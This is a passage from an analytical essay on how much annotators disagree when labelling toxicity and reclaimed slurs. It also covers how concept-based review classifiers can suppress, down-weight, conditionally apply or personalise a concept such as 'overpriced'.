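*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports how much students agreed after three rounds of training. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives figures for several existing datasets. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the United States to rate posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about slurs that target their groups.

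| Judgement | Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, after training | 0.56 | *Something Just Like TRuST* |
| Toxicity towards each of eight groups | 0.30 to 0.47 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Toxicity; safety; politeness | 0.27; 0.24; 0.44 | *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* |
| Whether a slur is reclaimed (Italian; Spanish; English) | 0.60; 0.30; 0.16 | Ferrando and colleagues |
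| Whether a slur is derogatory | 0.19 to 0.33 | Chance and colleagues |
| Which type of reclamation a post shows, if any | 0.05 to 0.18 | Chance and colleagues |

Alpha can be low just because one answer is rare. In Ferrando and colleagues' data, 19 per cent of the Italian posts and 9 per cent of the English ones count as reclaimed. If individual annotators said "yes" at about those rates, two annotators would give the same answer 88 per cent of the time in Italian and 87 per cent in English, despite the very different alphas. The English agreement would come mostly from both annotators saying "no". The low alpha is still a problem for a detector, which has to learn from the few posts where somebody said "yes".

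People also disagree about entailment, which Sun and colleagues used to check their flips. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict such disagreements. One of its datasets has 500 pairs of texts from MNLI, the corpus bart-large-mnli is named after, with new labels from four annotators. For the premise "yeah i can believe that" and the hypothesis "I agree with what you said", two annotators chose entailment and two chose neither entailment nor contradiction. People could disagree in the same way about whether a review that says "not cheap, but you're paying for the view" means the customer finds the place overpriced. For such reviews, the entailment model's answer is used in place of a human judgement on which people would disagree.

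### Annotators' background and the writer's identity

Suvarna and colleagues collected three ratings of each post from members of the group it concerned and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. Existing moderation tools matched the members' labels only 63.6 per cent of the time on average. Adding an invented conversation around a post also changed some labels, from harmless to toxic for some groups and from toxic to harmless for others.

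The 27.5 per cent overstates the effect of background, because trios from the same population would often disagree too. If every annotator, whatever her background, had a 75 per cent chance of giving the more common answer, the majorities of two separate trios would differ on about 26 per cent of posts. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between members' and outsiders' ratings, so background has some effect.

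Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how annotators' demographics relate to their judgements of offensiveness in three datasets. Two annotators agreed on whether a text was offensive 63 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Whether they belonged to the same demographic group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation among people judging the same text.

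Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating the labels of a group's own members as the standard. The later study on slurs, led by one of those colleagues, Christina Chance, shows how hard this advice is to apply. Its annotators all belonged to the groups concerned and still agreed very little. The study is small, with only six to nine people per slur, all recruited through networks for AI researchers. But if members of a group disagree this much, labels from a few of them can't establish what the group thinks.

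Annotators also changed their answers depending on who they imagined had written a post. Chance and colleagues asked them whether a moderation program should report each post, first supposing that its author belonged to the group targeted by the slur and then that the author did not. They compared the share of "yes" answers with the scores of Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. The detector in effect scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. For a slur against women, its scores were slightly closer to the answers for an insider.

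A writer's dialect can cause a similar error. Suvarna and colleagues cite work from 2019 linking racial bias in hate-speech detectors to ignorance of dialect and reclaimed language. If a detector for "abusive language" wrongly flags text in one dialect, suppressing the concept stops the classifier from unfairly penalizing that dialect's speakers, but it also stops the classifier from counting real abuse. Retraining the detector on examples from that dialect would address the cause.

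### Splitting a concept or reducing its weight

A user who wants to ignore high prices but not undisclosed charges could split "overpriced" into narrower concepts and suppress only some of them. CB-LLM's list already contains "hidden fees", so she could leave that concept on. But its detector may not separate undisclosed charges from high prices, since in the 2024 classifier it also responded to the haircut review, a complaint about an ordinary price increase.

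Narrower concepts are not always easier to judge. Chance and colleagues distinguished pride in a reclaimed slur from its use as a sign of camaraderie, and some annotators could not tell the two apart. Merging them into a single "reclaimed" label barely changed agreement, measured by alpha, which rose slightly for two slurs and fell for the third. Factual questions don't guarantee agreement either. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, annotators agreed more on which group a post targeted (0.66) than on whether it was toxic (0.56), but in Chance and colleagues' study, they agreed no more on whom a slur was directed at than on whether it was derogatory. Before splitting "overpriced", a user could ask a few people to sort 100 complaints into the proposed categories and check whether they agree.

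The other alternatives keep the concept but change how much of its contribution counts. Let m be the share that remains:

new difference = margin − (1 − m) · v(k) · a(k)

Full suppression sets m to 0, and reducing the weight sets it to a fixed number between 0 and 1. In the invented Review A, which praised the curry but complained about the price, the margin was 1.2 and "overpriced" contributed 3.0, so the review turns positive once m falls below 0.6. Review C, about cold soup and a long wait, had a margin of 0.6 and a false contribution of 1.0, so it turns positive only when m falls below 0.4. Halving the weight therefore flips Review A, as the user wanted, and leaves Review C correctly negative.

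Other numbers could reverse that result. A smaller reduction generally flips only some of the reviews that suppression flips, namely those where the concept contributes most relative to the margin. This suits a user who thinks price should matter less, and it is a reasonable compromise when people's thresholds differ. It does not help when a word's meaning varies, because halving the weight of a slur reduces its effect as much in attacks as in reclaimed uses. Sun and colleagues tested only complete removal in their case study, so the effect of intermediate weights on Yelp is unknown.

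### Suppressing a concept under a condition

The share m can also depend on the text. For price, it could be 1 when the review mentions an undisclosed charge and 0 otherwise. This requires a second detector, which will also make mistakes. In the two-city example, suppose this detector finds 80 per cent of the complaints about undisclosed charges and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of those about ordinary prices. Price would then make 55 reviews negative in the expensive city and 34 in the cheap one. The gap would fall from 14 percentage points to about 2, and 72 of the 90 legitimate complaints would still count.

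Some recent systems for detecting reclaimed slurs use conditions of this kind. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) assumes that members of the LGBTQ+ community are more likely to reclaim such words, so its system estimates from posts and biographies whether the writer is a member and uses that estimate when it classifies the slur. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a system that uses a separate decision boundary for each language because speakers reclaim slurs differently across languages and cultures.

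A condition based on the writer's identity, unlike one about service charges, requires the program to predict strangers' sexual orientation. Someone who keeps hers out of her biography may lose a post that would have stayed up if she had disclosed it.

Evidence from language models also suggests that separating the uses of a concept is difficult. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. Each pair contains one harmful and one benign use of a concept. They trained models on both kinds of text, then applied four methods meant to remove only the harmful uses. The benchmark covers models that write text and methods that change their weights, so its results do not carry over directly to concept-based classifiers.

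Its main measure, contextual separation, is the average helpfulness of a model's answers to benign requests minus the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best method scored 0.31, while a model that had never trained on the harmful texts scored 0.62. One method, gradient ascent, cut harmfulness from 0.65 to 0.08 but also cut helpfulness from 0.59 to 0.22. Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so the methods may have separated them partly by style.

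The design would transfer to reviews more easily than the results would. One could write pairs of reviews that differ only in whether the customer objects to a high menu price or to an undisclosed charge. The score would be the share of undisclosed-charge complaints that still count after the edit, minus the share of menu-price complaints that still count. Suppressing "overpriced" would score 0 if no other concept responds to price, because neither kind of complaint would count. The imperfect conditional edit above would score 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7.

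### Separate settings for each user

If m depends on the reader instead of the text, nobody has to accept another person's threshold. A reader on a tight budget could keep "overpriced" at full weight while another switches it off, with both using the same detectors. For CB-LLM on Yelp, this requires storing at most 248 numbers per reader.

Guessing these settings from a reader's demographic group would probably work poorly. When Wang and colleagues gave language models an annotator's demographic profile to reason about, the models' balanced accuracy on that person's judgements rose only from 0.587 to 0.588. The profiles did improve estimates of how a whole population would judge a text, lowering the average squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging over many people largely cancels out individual differences, so small group differences become visible. A default setting for a group could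 therefore suit its average member but be wrong for many others.

An annotator's past labels are more useful than demographic information for predicting their answers. An earlier edition of the competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), evaluated predictions of the distribution of annotators' answers. In 2025, Leonardelli and colleagues also asked teams to predict each annotator's answer. The winning team gave a language model examples of how each annotator had labelled other texts, which improved its predictions considerably, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did predict better when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

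Even so, the winning system mispredicted 28.9 per cent of individual judgements of irony, compared with 31.6 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The best system for the entailment dataset did much better, with an error rate of 12.4 per cent compared with 34.5 per cent for guessing the most common answer. But that dataset had only four annotators, and the leading systems used the annotators' written explanations of their labels. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well such systems would work for a new user.

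With a concept-based classifier, a reader can turn concepts on or off herself, without labelling examples first. She would still need to check which reviews' predictions flip, since her own satisfaction with the settings is weak evidence that they work.

Separate settings for each user don't help when one decision applies to everyone. A reader can hide posts that offend her, but when a platform removes a post, no reader can see it, and when a delivery company drops a restaurant because of its negative reviews, no customer can order from it there. The operator then has to choose a common rule, and the people affected need to know what it is and how to challenge it.
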